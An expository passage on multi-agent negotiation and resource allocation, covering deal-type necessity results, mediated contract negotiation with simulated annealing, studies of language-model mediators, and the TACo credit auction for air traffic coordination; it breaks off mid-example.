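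Allowing single-item, cluster, swap and multi-agent deals together does not cover every case. This follows from Sandholm's *necessity theorem*, which Endriss and colleagues later corrected and extended. According to the theorem, for any deal that does not consist of two separate deals between separate groups of agents, there are values and a starting allocation for which the agents cannot reach the system optimum without making exactly that deal.

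To prove it, call the allocation before the deal A and the allocation after it A′. Let each agent value its bundle in A at 1, its bundle in A′ at 1, and every other bundle at 0. Then choose one agent whose bundle the deal changes, and lower its value for its bundle in A to 0. With n agents, the sum is n at A′ and n − 1 at A. A third allocation could reach n only if every agent held its bundle from A or from A′, but then the deal would split into separate parts, which the theorem excludes. So no third allocation has a sum above n − 1, and the deal from A to A′ is the only deal starting at A that raises the sum.

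The exclusion is necessary. If one item moves from agent 1 to agent 2 while another moves from agent 3 to agent 4, and the whole deal raises the sum, then at least one of the two transfers raises the sum on its own, and the agents can start with that one. Earlier statements of the theorem omitted this condition.

The agents in the proof only divide bundles into good and bad, so even very simple preferences can require complicated deals. Endriss and colleagues prove the same for agents that never value a bundle less when an item is added. They also prove it for trade without payments, where reaching a Pareto-efficient allocation may require a particular deal. Any protocol that limits the number of items or agents in a deal will therefore fail in some cases, even with unlimited time and computing power. The theorem does not establish how common those cases are.

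### When one item at a time is enough

The problem cases all involve bundles whose value differs from the sum of their items' separate values. If every agent's values are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is always worth exactly that sum, one-item deals with payments always lead to the system optimum. As long as some agent values an item more than its owner does, the owner can sell it to that agent, which raises the total of all agents' values. Trade therefore ends only when each item belongs to an agent that values it most. This allocation is optimal because, with additive values, the total can be computed item by item.

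Endriss and colleagues also report an intermediate case, in which the items divide into groups of at most k, the groups are the same for every agent, and items affect each other's value only within a group. Deals of up to k items are then enough. In the pair example k is 2, so the protocol only needs to allow deals of up to two items.

Chevaleyre and colleagues extend additive values slightly, by allowing a fixed value for holding nothing, and prove that one-item deals cannot guarantee the optimum for any broader class of values. Their proof shows that a single agent outside this class can prevent the group from reaching the optimum, even if the protocol allows two agents to exchange any number of items. Suppose agent 1 values a pair of items at 10 and either one alone at 0. Agents 2 and 3 each hold one of the items and value only that item, at 4. Buying both items would raise the sum from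 8 to 10, but buying only one would lower it to 4, so agent 1 has to reach a deal with both owners at once.

One-item deals can still work well when agents' values are not additive. If each of two agents wants exactly one of two items and would be worse off with both, one-item deals leave each agent with one. Such cases are hard to distinguish from the failures because success can depend on the combination of the agents' values. In the swap example, one-item deals would have been enough if both agents had agent 1's values, or if both had agent 2's. They fail only when one agent has each set of values, so testing agents one at a time cannot identify exactly the systems in which one-item deals work.

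Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that testing all the agents' values together is NP-hard for many common ways of describing values, even with two agents. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size.

Without payments, additive values do not guarantee that one-item deals reach the highest sum. An agent that values its item at 4 will not give it to one that values it at 7, because it would lose value. One-item deals do reach the highest sum if every agent values each item at either 0 or 1 and adds up the values, because an agent that values an item at 0 loses nothing by giving it to one that values it at 1. Chevaleyre and colleagues extend this to agents that like, dislike or are indifferent to each item, provided that they all agree on how much a liked or disliked item is worth.

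### How many deals it takes and how hard they are to find

One-item deals are popular because they are easy to list and to put into a protocol. With n agents and m items, there are (n − 1) × m possible one-item deals at any moment, since each item can go to any of the other agents. There are nᵐ − 1 possible deals of any kind. For 10 agents and 20 items, that is 180 one-item deals out of about 10²⁰ in total. By the convergence theorem, an acceptable deal exists whenever the agents are short of the optimum, but they may be unable to find it among so many.

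Small deals are easy to find, but the agents may need many of them. Agents willing to accept temporary losses could reach any allocation of m items in at most m one-item deals, by giving each item directly to its final owner. Dunne shows that the number can be far larger if every deal has to raise the sum of the agents' utilities.

In a small example with four items, agent 1 starts with none and should end up with items 1, 2 and 4. Three transfers would do it, but the only sequence in which each one-item deal raises the sum takes seven:

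- Agent 1 receives items 1, 3 and 2, in that order.
- It gives item 1 back.
- It receives item 4, gives item 3 back, and receives item 1 again.

With the values used here, each deal along the path raises the sum by 1. Every allocation off the path has a sum of 0, and no one-item deal skips a step.

Dunne builds longer paths of the same kind for more items. With two agents and m items, where m is at least seven, the shortest acceptable sequence in some cases takes at least (77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2 deals. For 20 items, that is 315,390 deals instead of 20. If an extra item never makes a bundle less valuable, Dunne's bound is lower but still exponential, at about 0.6 × 2^(m/2) for even m from 14 upwards, or 613 deals for 20 items. The same bounds hold without payments.

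Limiting the number of agents in a deal can have a similar effect. Dunne constructs cases in which k agents can reallocate resources in a single deal, but the same reallocation would take exponentially many acceptable deals if each involved at most k − 1 agents. It would be impossible through acceptable deals that each involved at most k − 2.

Finding out whether an acceptable sequence exists can also be hard. Dunne cites a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether acceptable one-item deals can lead from one given allocation to another with a higher sum. This holds even for two agents that never value a bundle less when an item is added. An agent that plans ahead may therefore have to search for a long time before finding that no such sequence exists.

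Dunne acknowledges that the values in these constructions are highly artificial and unlikely to occur in real applications. Each deal must raise the sum of the agents' values, so the number of deals cannot exceed the number of different sums possible. If each of the m items is worth 0 or 1 to every agent, and an agent values a set of items at the total of their individual values, the sum lies between 0 and m and trade ends after at most m deals. Long sequences require many small improvements, which real trading costs would make unattractive. In Dunne's four-item example, a cost of more than 1 per deal would stop the agents before their first trade.

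A designer most needs to know which items affect each other's value. If none do, one-item deals are enough, and if the items fall into small groups, the protocol can allow bundles of that size. Otherwise the agents will probably stop short of the optimum, and they may have no practical way to tell how far short.

A central party could search for the larger deals instead. In a combinatorial auction, agents bid for whole bundles and an auctioneer chooses the set of bids with the highest total. In the pair example, agent 1 would bid 10 and agent 2 would bid 4, so the auctioneer would award the pair to agent 1, whoever held the items at first. If agent 2 had owned them, it would need at least 4 in return to accept this. Endriss and colleagues point out that centralised methods tend to produce either an optimal allocation or none in the time available. Step-by-step trade suits problems where the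 optimum cannot be reached but small improvements are still worth having.

Even those improvements are certain only if a deal does not affect agents outside it. Suppose that two firms' agents agree on a transfer that gains them 3 in total but costs a third firm 5 in lost business. The three firms' total then falls by 2. Trade between agents that accept only deals profitable to themselves can therefore move the system away from its optimum.

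## A mediator that keeps revising one draft contract

A long contract poses much the same problem as trade in bundles, because clauses often affect each other's value and there are too many combinations to check. People often handle this with *single-text mediation*, in which a mediator drafts a contract, the parties criticise it, and the mediator keeps revising the same draft in response.

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, tested a simple automated version. Two agents negotiated over 100 possible clauses, each either in the contract or out of it, so there were about 10³⁰ possible contracts. The mediator started from a random contract and proposed adding or removing one randomly chosen clause. If both agents voted to accept, the changed contract became the new draft. Otherwise the mediator returned to the last draft both had accepted and tried another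 change. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), a second article on the same experiments, reports that each run lasted 2,500 proposals.

Each agent valued a contract by adding up a number for every pair of clauses in it:

U = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ

Here Sᵢ is 1 if clause i is in the contract and 0 otherwise. Hᵢⱼ is what the agent gains or loses from having clauses i and j together, and Hᵢᵢ is the value of clause i by itself. Klein and colleagues drew the H values at random between −1 and +1, separately for each agent and each run. The joint objective was the sum of the two agents' utilities, and the agents could not pay each other.

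### Why small improvements run out

Suppose two clauses are worth −0.4 each to both agents, but having both adds another 1.8, so together they are worth 1.0. A draft with neither clause is a *local peak* because adding either one makes it worse, even though adding both makes it better. One-item deals get stuck for the same reason. Wi-Fi networks are a practical case, since the best channel for one access point depends on the channels its neighbours use. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applies the same kind of mediation to these networks.

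An agent that accepts only improvements is called a *hill-climber*. When one agent chose a contract alone by repeatedly making the best available change, it reached about 97% of the value that a more thorough search found, so local peaks are not much of an obstacle to a single agent here. Two agents get stuck sooner because each change has to please both. If each agent would welcome 10 of the 100 possible changes, and their preferences are unrelated, only about one change would suit them both. In one typical run, the mediator found only two contracts that improved on the previous draft for both hill-climbers.

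Two hill-climbing agents reached, on average, 86% of the highest possible combined value. That maximum is an estimate, because 10³⁰ contracts are too many to check. When the clauses did not affect each other's value, Klein and colleagues report an average of 98%.

The agents compare each proposal with the last accepted draft, not with having no contract. A hill-climber is therefore guaranteed only that the final contract is no worse for it than the random one the mediator started from.

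### Accepting a worse draft early on

*Simulated annealing*, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal, gets past local peaks by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. An agent that uses it, an *annealer*, accepts a proposal with probability

P(accept) = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T))

where ΔU is the value the agent would lose and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. If the change is an improvement, ΔU is negative and the agent always accepts. If the change would cost it 0.4, as in the example, it accepts with probability 67% at a temperature of 1 but only 2% at a temperature of 0.1. At the higher temperature, two annealers would both accept the first clause about 45% of the time, and both would then welcome the second. By the end of the negotiation, an annealer behaves like a hill-climber.

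For each pairing, the table shows the sum as a percentage of the best possible sum, and each agent's own score as a percentage of what it would get from its ideal contract.

| Pairing | Sum | Each agent's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 73% and 74% |
| One of each | 86% | Hill-climber 99%, annealer 51% |
| Two annealers | 98% | 84% each |

The agents' preferences conflict, so no contract scores 100% for both. A score of 84% each is close to the system optimum.

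Two annealers do better than two hill-climbers, both individually and together. But against an annealer, an agent gets 99% by climbing and 84% by annealing, and against a hill-climber, it gets about 73% by climbing and 51% by annealing. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each agent does better by climbing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated by annealing. At a high temperature, an annealer accepts almost anything, so a hill-climber can pull the draft towards its own favourite contract.

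Klein and colleagues tried two ways for agents to protect themselves. In the first, an agent begins as an annealer and switches to hill-climbing if the other agent rejects too many proposals. The difference in rejection rates becomes clear only after several hundred proposals, but the first 100 settle 40–60% of the final sum. Against a hill-climber, a switching agent scored 340 points, compared with 180 for an annealer that never switched and 400 for another hill-climber. The second method, starting the annealer at a lower temperature, removed its disadvantage, but the sum was only slightly higher than for two hill-climbers.

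### Moving the annealing into the mediator

The solution that worked was to leave the agents as hill-climbers and have the mediator do the annealing, so that neither agent has to volunteer a concession the other could exploit. The mediator sometimes continues from a draft that one or both agents rejected, and does so less often as the negotiation goes on.

With plain yes-or-no votes, the results were clearly worse than with two annealing agents. Klein and colleagues therefore had the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adopts a change if the two votes add up to zero or more, and otherwise adopts it only with the annealing probability. A strong accept overrides a weak reject, which lets through changes that help one agent a lot and hurt the other a little. Over many changes, each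 agent gains from some overrides and loses from others, so the overrides partly replace side payments. The final contracts averaged about 99% of the best possible sum.

An agent can abuse this system by calling all its votes strong. Limiting the number of strong votes did not help, because an exaggerating agent could save them for the end. A running parity rule helped by never letting either agent get more than three overrides ahead of the other.

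| Voting | Sum, no parity rule | Own scores, no parity rule | Sum, parity rule | Own scores, parity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 99% | 84% each | 98% | 84% each |
| One exaggerates | 93% | Exaggerator 93%, truthful agent 66% | 92% | Exaggerator 78%, truthful agent 81% |
| Both exaggerate | 92% | 81% each | 91% | 79% each |

Without the rule, an agent does better by exaggerating whether the other agent exaggerates or not, which recreates the prisoner's dilemma. The rule makes truthful voting the better choice in both cases, because overrides are scarce and an exaggerator wastes them on changes that matter little to it. The same pattern held when agents exaggerated at random or only near the end. Klein and colleagues had no proof that it holds for every strategy, and they expected contracts in which three or more clauses interact at once to be harder.

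### What the agents must trust the mediator with

Like an arbiter, this mediator can adopt a change over an agent's objection. An agent may therefore end up with a contract worse for it than an earlier draft, even though agents do better on average than they would as two hill-climbers. A designer could restore the veto with a final vote, in which each agent compares the finished contract with what it would get without a deal.

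The agents also have to trust the mediator to overrule votes impartially, because an agent whose rejection is overruled cannot tell whether the decision was random or biased. The parity rule only limits the damage a biased mediator can do. The mediator can also infer a good deal about what an agent wants from its 2,500 votes, so it has to keep them confidential.

Klein and colleagues also designed a version without a mediator. The agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and the other agent votes. If the votes alone would not carry a change, a dice roll that both agents can see determines whether it is adopted. Each agent starts with two tokens and must hand one over whenever it overrides the other. This version also averaged 99% of the best sum, and it took only about 200 exchanges because agents propose changes they want.

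### Mapping which clauses depend on each other

The annealing mediator has no information about the contract and changes clauses at random. A *utility graph* shows it how the clauses are related, with a point for each clause and a line between any two that affect each other's value. *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*, by Robu, Somefun and La Poutré, used such graphs to guide an agent in two-party talks, which reached Pareto-efficient outcomes in few steps.

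Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, give the graph to a mediator, which looks for a few clauses that connect otherwise separate groups. Suppose one clause links a group of four to a group of three. Checking every combination of the eight clauses takes 2⁸ = 256 valuations. If the mediator fixes the linking clause, it can find the best setting of each group separately, which takes 2⁴ + 2³ = 24 valuations. It does this once with the clause in and once with it out, for 48 in total.

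The mediator asks the agents what they would gain from different combinations and selects the contract with the highest total gain. Because a payment accompanies the deal, this contract is also Pareto-efficient. Unlike annealing, the method always finds the optimum if the graph is right and the agents answer truthfully. Agents that do not want to reveal values can instead say which of two contracts they prefer, but the mediator must then ask roughly 4 to 5.5 times as many questions.

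The number of questions depends heavily on the shape of the graph. For 50 clauses with 50 dependencies, the mediator needed about 61,000 questions on average when a few clauses had most of the dependencies, and about 807,000 when the dependencies were spread at random. The method fails when nearly every clause affects every other, because no small set of clauses then separates the rest. In the 2003 contracts, all 4,950 pairs of the 100 clauses interacted. Robu and Klein consider such dense contracts very unlikely in practice.

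Somebody also has to supply the utility graph. *Learning the Structure of Utility Graphs Used in Multi-issue Negotiation* (Robu and La Poutre, 2009) estimates it with collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend products. *Efficient Issue-Grouping Approach for Multi-Issues Negotiation between Exaggerator Agents* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2011) splits the contract into largely independent parts and uses voting with a limit on the number of strong votes.

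### Language models as mediators

People cannot vote on thousands of drafts or score every combination of clauses, but they can explain what they want, and a language model can turn their explanations into a draft. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately and drafted a replacement contract. The replacement took effect only if both sides accepted it, so the existing deal served as the disagreement outcome.

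Both sides accepted the new draft in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 drafts, and the changes were mostly additions, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements contained any terms besides the price. The timing probably made people more candid, because once the price is fixed, a buyer can admit to an urgent deadline without the seller charging more.

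People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it. Some of this difference may come from the attention people received by being interviewed, since the other pairs had no interview. Yang and Nyarko also measured opinions rather than payoffs, so the experiment cannot show how close the new contracts came to the Pareto frontier.

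Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, scored the outcomes of 164 simulated disputes over an online purchase. A human seller faced a buyer played by a language model, with either a language model, an untrained person or nobody as mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see the parties' stated priorities. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI mediator's advantage in joint points grew as the parties' priorities diverged, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

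A mediator usually has to infer the parties' priorities. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) found that a system built from several language-model modules inferred them with 36% less error than human mediators.

The importance of this information is clearest in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), where all the parties were language models. The study gave two agents different stocks of two goods and compared direct bargaining with mediation in the same 30 markets. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the total gain. A trade went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. When the mediator knew exactly what each good was worth to each agent, the results came close to the maximum. When it knew only how each agent ranked the goods, or less, the agents did better bargaining directly, because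 they could learn from each other's offers.

Exact values had the opposite effect in direct bargaining, where all four models tested achieved lower total gains when the agents knew each other's values than when they knew only the rankings. This favours giving exact values to a mediator and withholding them from the other side. However, the experiment gave the mediator true values, and agents that had to report their own would have the same reasons to misstate them as the exaggerating voters had.

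## Four aircraft trading credits to agree on an arrival order

Agents can also choose a single option for the whole group without telling anyone how much they value it. In the *trading auction for consensus* (TACo), a 2025 method, agents offer each other credits until they all pick the same option. Im and colleagues build their air traffic framework on this method. The TACo test case has four aircraft heading for one waypoint, a fixed point on their routes. They must pass it one at a time, so some of them have to change speed, and their operators disagree about which.

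### The list of safe orders

A central coordinator first works out a safe timetable for every possible arrival order. If xᵢ is the shift in aircraft i's arrival time and kᵢ is its sensitivity to delay, the coordinator minimises Σkᵢxᵢ² while keeping every pair of aircraft at least a set time apart. Four aircraft can arrive in 24 orders, so there are up to 24 options.

Suppose two aircraft expect to arrive 10 seconds apart but need to be 60 seconds apart, and the later one is four times as sensitive to delay. If they keep their order, the lowest-penalty timetable brings the earlier aircraft forward by 40 seconds and delays the later one by 10, for a total penalty of 2,000. If they swap, it delays the earlier aircraft by 56 seconds and brings the later one forward by 14, for a total penalty of 3,920. The coordinator lists both timetables and lets the aircraft choose.

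The coordinator therefore oversees the negotiation by limiting the options. Safe separation depends only on its list, so the aircraft stay safely separated whichever option they choose. But the list contains only one timetable per arrival order, so the two aircraft cannot agree to keep their order and split the shift 30–20 instead of 40–10, although credits can compensate for some of the difference.

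*Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* calls the remaining choice *equilibrium selection*. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Each safe order is an equilibrium because an aircraft that left its agreed slot on its own would come too close to another. Choosing between them is difficult because the aircraft prefer different ones.

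### Bidding with promises

Agent i has a private cost Cᵢⱼ for each option j and a private value bᵢ for one credit, which might be an emission credit or a monetary token. Its profit from option j is

Jᵢⱼ = bᵢ(Oᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) − Cᵢⱼ

where Oᵢⱼ is the number of credits it would receive if j became final, and Pᵢⱼ the number it would pay. Both start at zero. The n agents then take turns:

- The agent whose turn it is broadcasts the option with the highest profit for it.
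- That choice adds nd to what the agent would pay under the option, where d is the *trading unit*, and adds d to what every agent would receive, including itself. In effect, it promises d credits to each of the others.
- If the same profits recur with the same agent to move, the agents have entered a *cycle*. If they all chose one option throughout the cycle, that option is final.
- If the cycle contains several options, the auction ends once every agent's profits within it differ by less than a small tolerance ε. Otherwise the agents multiply d by a factor below 1, such as 0.9, and carry on.

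No credits move until the end, when the agents settle the promises attached to the final option and drop the rest.

The TACo paper gives an example with two agents and two options, here called X and Y. X has a cost of 10 for agent 1 and 7 for agent 2, while Y has a cost of 4 for agent 1 and 9 for agent 2. A credit is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2, and the trading unit is 1. The last column shows what agent 1 would receive once each option was chosen, and agent 2 would receive the same amount with the opposite sign.

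| Turn | Agent | Profit from X | Profit from Y | Choice | Agent 1's credits under X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | −4 | Y | 0, −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −7 | −7.8 | X | +1, −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −9.2 | −4.8 | Y | +1, −2 |
| 4 | 2 | −8.2 | −6.6 | Y | +1, −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −9.2 | −4.8 | Y | – |

The position at turn 5 is the same as at turn 3, and both agents chose Y in between, so Y is final and agent 1 pays agent 2 one credit. The total cost of Y is 13, compared with 17 for X.

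Neither agent has to announce its costs or its credit value, but its choices reveal some information about them. Agent 2 preferred X when Y came with 1 credit, and Y when the difference in credits between the two had grown to 3. Agent 1 can infer that avoiding Y is worth between 1 and 3 credits to agent 2. The true figure is 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

### Why the auction ends

Profits change only in steps of d × bᵢ. They also stay within fixed limits, because an agent never picks an option worse for it than its current average, and each pick lowers the profit by a fixed amount. There are therefore finitely many possible positions, and the agents must eventually repeat one.

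Within a cycle, each agent's payments and receipts under every option must balance. An agent pays nd each time it chooses an option and receives d each time any agent does, so all n agents must have chosen that option equally often. In the TACo proof, it follows that an agent's profits from the options in a cycle differ by at most (m + 1)(n − 1)d × b_max, where m is the number of options and b_max is the highest credit value. As d shrinks, this limit eventually falls below ε and the auction ends.

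The proof allows the agents to cycle for up to n × ((m + 1)(n − 1))ⁿᵐ steps each time the unit shrinks, where n is the number of agents and m is the number of possible orders. For four aircraft and 24 orders, that is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ steps. In the simulations, the median was 53 steps and the maximum was 380.

### What the auction minimises

Im and colleagues point out that TACo does not optimise any system objective, but a short calculation shows that its payment rule leads the agents to minimise a particular quantity.

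Let Tᵢⱼ = Oᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ be agent i's net credits under option j. Each choice charges one agent nd and gives d to each of the n agents, so the net credits under any option add up to zero. Dividing agent i's profit by its credit value gives

Jᵢⱼ / bᵢ = Tᵢⱼ − Cᵢⱼ / bᵢ

Suppose that every agent ends up liking option j at least as much as option k, so that Jᵢⱼ ≥ Jᵢₖ for all i. Dividing each inequality by bᵢ and adding them up makes the credits cancel, which leaves

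Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ / bᵢ ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢₖ / bᵢ

The final option therefore has the lowest *weighted cost*, which is calculated by dividing each agent's cost by the value it puts on a credit and adding the results. In the example, the weighted cost is 12.5 credits for Y and 18.3 for X.

The result is only approximate because the agents keep exchanging credits during a cycle. When an agent takes its turn, it has just received d from each agent that moved earlier in the round. If all the agents settle on one option, that option's weighted cost can exceed the lowest on the list by up to n(n − 1)/2 trading units, or 6 units for four aircraft. If the last cycle contains several options, the excess is at most ε × Σ(1/bᵢ).

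If all agents value credits equally, dividing costs by that value does not change the ranking, so the option with the lowest weighted cost is the system optimum among the listed options. If their valuations differ by at most a factor of r, the total cost is at most r times the optimum, apart from the effect of the trading unit.

A large trading unit can make the result depend on who starts, and can lead the agents to the option with the higher total cost. Suppose that credits are worth 1 to both agents, option M costs them 0 and 8, option N costs them 5 and 0, and the unit is 10. Agent 1 starts by choosing M, promising 10 credits to agent 2, which more than covers agent 2's cost of 8. Agent 2 also chooses M, the promises cancel out, and the auction ends with a total cost of 8 instead of 5. If agent 2 had started, both would have chosen N. With a unit of 1, N wins whoever starts.

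The TACo paper acknowledges that the result generally depends on the order of turns, and suggests rotating or randomising who starts. By the calculation above, turn order can change the chosen option only if the options' weighted costs are close relative to the trading unit or the tolerance. A small trading unit therefore also helps, but it must be small from the start, because the agents never shrink it if they all agree on one option straight away.

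### When agents value credits differently

Suppose that agent 1 values a credit at 2 and agent 2 values it at 0.5.

| Option | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Total cost | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| S | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

S has the lower total, but the auction selects R. Agent 2 would pay up to 12 credits to avoid S, and 5 credits would compensate agent 1 for R. If agent 2 pays agent 1 any amount between 5 and 12 credits, both agents prefer R with the payment to S without it.

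Whether the total or the agents' own measure is misleading here depends on what the credits are. If they are tokens with no use outside the negotiation, agent 2 may value them little only because it has many. Handing them over doesn't reduce delay or fuel burn, so R wastes 4 units of real cost. This concern applies to the framework that Im and colleagues build on TACo, where an agent's credit value is inversely proportional to its reserve. The costs of agents with large reserves therefore count for more.

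If the credits have real uses, the total omits the benefit of moving them between agents. When 8 credits move from agent 2 to agent 1, agent 2 loses 4 and agent 1 gains 16. With that payment, R leaves the agents with 6 and −4, compared with 0 and −6 under S. But they could get this benefit without R. If they also had money, in the same units as their costs, they could choose S and agent 1 could buy the 8 credits for 8. This would leave them with 8 and −2, which is better for both than R. The outcome with the lower total is therefore the better choice whenever agents can trade credits separately. An open market for credits would also make their credit values converge, and TACo would then select S.

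The weighted costs do not require the agents to use common units. The Nash product does not either, but the totals of 10 and 6 do. The weighted costs are measured in credits, and changing an agent's units changes its costs and its credit value by the same factor, so its weighted costs stay the same.

### What each agent is guaranteed

The agents do not reach the payment that would make R attractive to both. If agent 1 starts and the unit is 1, the auction ends with agent 2 paying only 3 credits. This leaves agent 1 with −4, although S without payments would have cost it nothing. Agent 1 accepts R because it promised 3 credits under S during the bidding, so S would now leave it with −6.

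An agent in TACo therefore decides whether to accept an option by comparing it with the other options, including the promises attached to them. The agents have no disagreement outcome, and the designers' claim that each choice is rational for the agent applies only once it has agreed to take part.

The rules do provide a weaker guarantee that, apart from a few trading units, no agent ends up worse off than it would be on average with a random option from the list. Over a full round, each agent promises n − 1 trading units and is promised the same amount, so its net credits across all the options add up to zero and its average profit over the list does not change. It always picks an option at least as good as that average. For agent 1, the average of R and S is −5, and it gets −4.

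Options on the list that the agents do not choose can still affect the payments. Suppose the designers' example also included an option Z, with a cost of 30 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. Its total cost of 35 is far higher than that of X or Y, and the agents still settle on Y. But agent 2 now starts by bidding for Z, its preferred option, so agent 1 has to promise more before agent 2 agrees to Y, and the final payment rises from 1 credit to 2. An agent can therefore gain from adding an option that nobody will adopt, so it matters that the coordinator, not the aircraft, draws up the list. An option that is bad for both agents would have no effect, because neither would bid for it.

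### Results with four aircraft

TACo's designers ran 1,000 simulated approaches with four aircraft and 24 orders, and drew the expected arrival times, sensitivities to delay and credit values at random. They compared TACo with four other ways to choose from the same list:

- a majority vote, with ties broken at random
- a *random dictator*, in which one aircraft chooses for everyone
- a *utilitarian* coordinator, which imposes the order with the lowest total cost
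- an *egalitarian* coordinator, which imposes the fairest order

The optimality gap is the percentage by which the total cost exceeds the utilitarian coordinator's. TACo's gap was 0% at the third quartile, so it found the best order on the list in at least three-quarters of the runs. The largest gap was 20.3%. Because the aircraft valued credits differently, some gaps are to be expected even with a very small trading unit.

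The designers measured fairness with the *Gini index*, which for costs c₁ to cₙ is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ cᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all the agents bear the same cost and, with four agents, 0.75 if one of them bears the entire cost. TACo's median was 0.181, about as unequal as costs of 2, 3, 4 and 5. This was the lowest median of the five methods, lower than the egalitarian coordinator's, because the credits compensate the aircraft that bear more of the delay. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since none of the other methods included payments. A utilitarian coordinator that knew the aircraft's costs and also moved credits between them could presumably have matched TACo on both measures.

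In a few runs, trading made the outcome less fair. This happened when the orders cost the aircraft nearly the same to begin with, so the payments were large compared with the differences they were meant to even out. The designers recommend setting the trading unit and tolerance in proportion to the costs at stake.

The aircraft would announce their choices over ADS-B, the system they already use to broadcast their positions. At one message per second, the median negotiation would take 53 seconds and the longest 6 minutes 20 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 knots would cover about 26 nautical miles during the longest negotiation, so the aircraft would have to begin negotiating well before the waypoint.

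Stopping the auction early made the outcome less efficient and less fair. When the designers stopped it at the fifth step, after each aircraft had chosen once, and imposed the most popular option so far, the median gap rose from 0% to 182.7% and the median Gini index rose to 0.449. Reducing the trading unit by more than 10% at a time saved no noticeable time, while reducing it by only 1% at a time raised the maximum to 1,680 steps with little effect on cost or fairness.

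In a separate test with random costs, the designers tried up to 10 agents and 100 options. The number of rounds grew more slowly than the number of options but faster than the number of agents. For aircraft, the list of options becomes a problem before the auction does. Ten aircraft can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so a coordinator would have to leave most of them off the list, perhaps including the best one.

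### Agents that plan ahead

*Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management* lists incentive compatibility as a property of TACo. The term usually means that agents have no reason to depart from the rules, but TACo has this property only within a single turn. Given the current promises, an agent does best by choosing the option with the highest profit. TACo's designers leave out agents that consider how a choice will affect later turns.

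Such an agent can do better by holding out. In the example with X and Y, suppose agent 2 chooses X again at turn 4, although Y is now better for it, and agent 1 responds with another promise under Y. If agent 2 then accepts Y, it receives 2 credits instead of 1. Its result improves from −7.8 to −6.6, while agent 1's result falls from −4.8 to −5.6. Holding out is risky if agent 2 does not know agent 1's costs, because each extra bid for X adds to what agent 2 would have to pay if agent 1 accepted X.

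The pricing procedure of Echenique and Núñez is designed for agents that plan ahead. With more than two agents, each one except the last sets prices for the next, and the last agent chooses the option. The total benefit is again the highest possible, and every agent but the first gets its average benefit across the listed options. The first agent keeps the rest. To reduce this advantage, the agents can bid for the right to go first, and the others share the winning bid equally. Any two agents' final results then differ only by the difference between their average benefits.

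In return, the agents have to know each other's preferences, which TACo does not require. In another method, *multibidding*, the agents bid on every option at once. The option with the highest total wins, and the agents pay what they bid for it and share the proceeds equally. *Experimental Evidence on the Multibidding Mechanism* reports laboratory tests in which people knew only their own valuations. They chose the efficient option in roughly three-quarters of cases, and most bid as the theory predicts.

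Limited funds are a problem for all these methods. *Price and Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2025), the published version of their work, extends their results to capped prices. TACo's basic rules set no limit on what an agent can promise, so an aircraft can win its preferred order with credits it does not have.

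## A central overseer for negotiating air traffic centres

En route centres control aircraft between airports, each within its own block of airspace. A line of thunderstorms can force dozens of flights to reroute, and a rerouting plan that relieves one centre may crowd its neighbour. Im and colleagues propose that the centres negotiate these plans themselves, using TACo, while a central authority oversees them.

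Im and colleagues add the overseer because TACo has no system objective and can only choose among the options it is given. The coordinator in the arrival-order case listed a timetable for every possible order, but here each centre proposes one plan, so if all the proposals are selfish, the centres have to settle on a selfish plan. They argue that this is not good enough where safety is at stake. In their review, existing methods either reach agreement without guaranteeing efficiency or secure efficiency by assuming cooperative agents or a central decision maker.

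### How a round works

Let Jᵢ(o) be centre i's cost for plan o, and wᵢ a weight that the overseer gives to that centre. All the weights start at zero. Each round has four steps:

- Each centre proposes the plan with the lowest *blended cost* for it, (Jᵢ(o) + Σₖ wₖJₖ(o)) / r, where r is the number of the round.
- The centres run TACo on the proposed plans, which gives them a plan and a set of credit payments.
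- The overseer compares each centre's net payment with its reserve of credits, Rᵢ. If every centre can afford its payment, the plan is final.
- Otherwise, the overseer adds a total of 1 to the weights and starts a new round. It divides this among the centres that overspent, in proportion to each one's *shortfall*, the missing credits as a fraction of its reserve.

In the first round, each centre considers only its own cost. In later rounds, it also considers the costs of centres for which the earlier agreements were too costly.

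Suppose two centres can choose among three plans.

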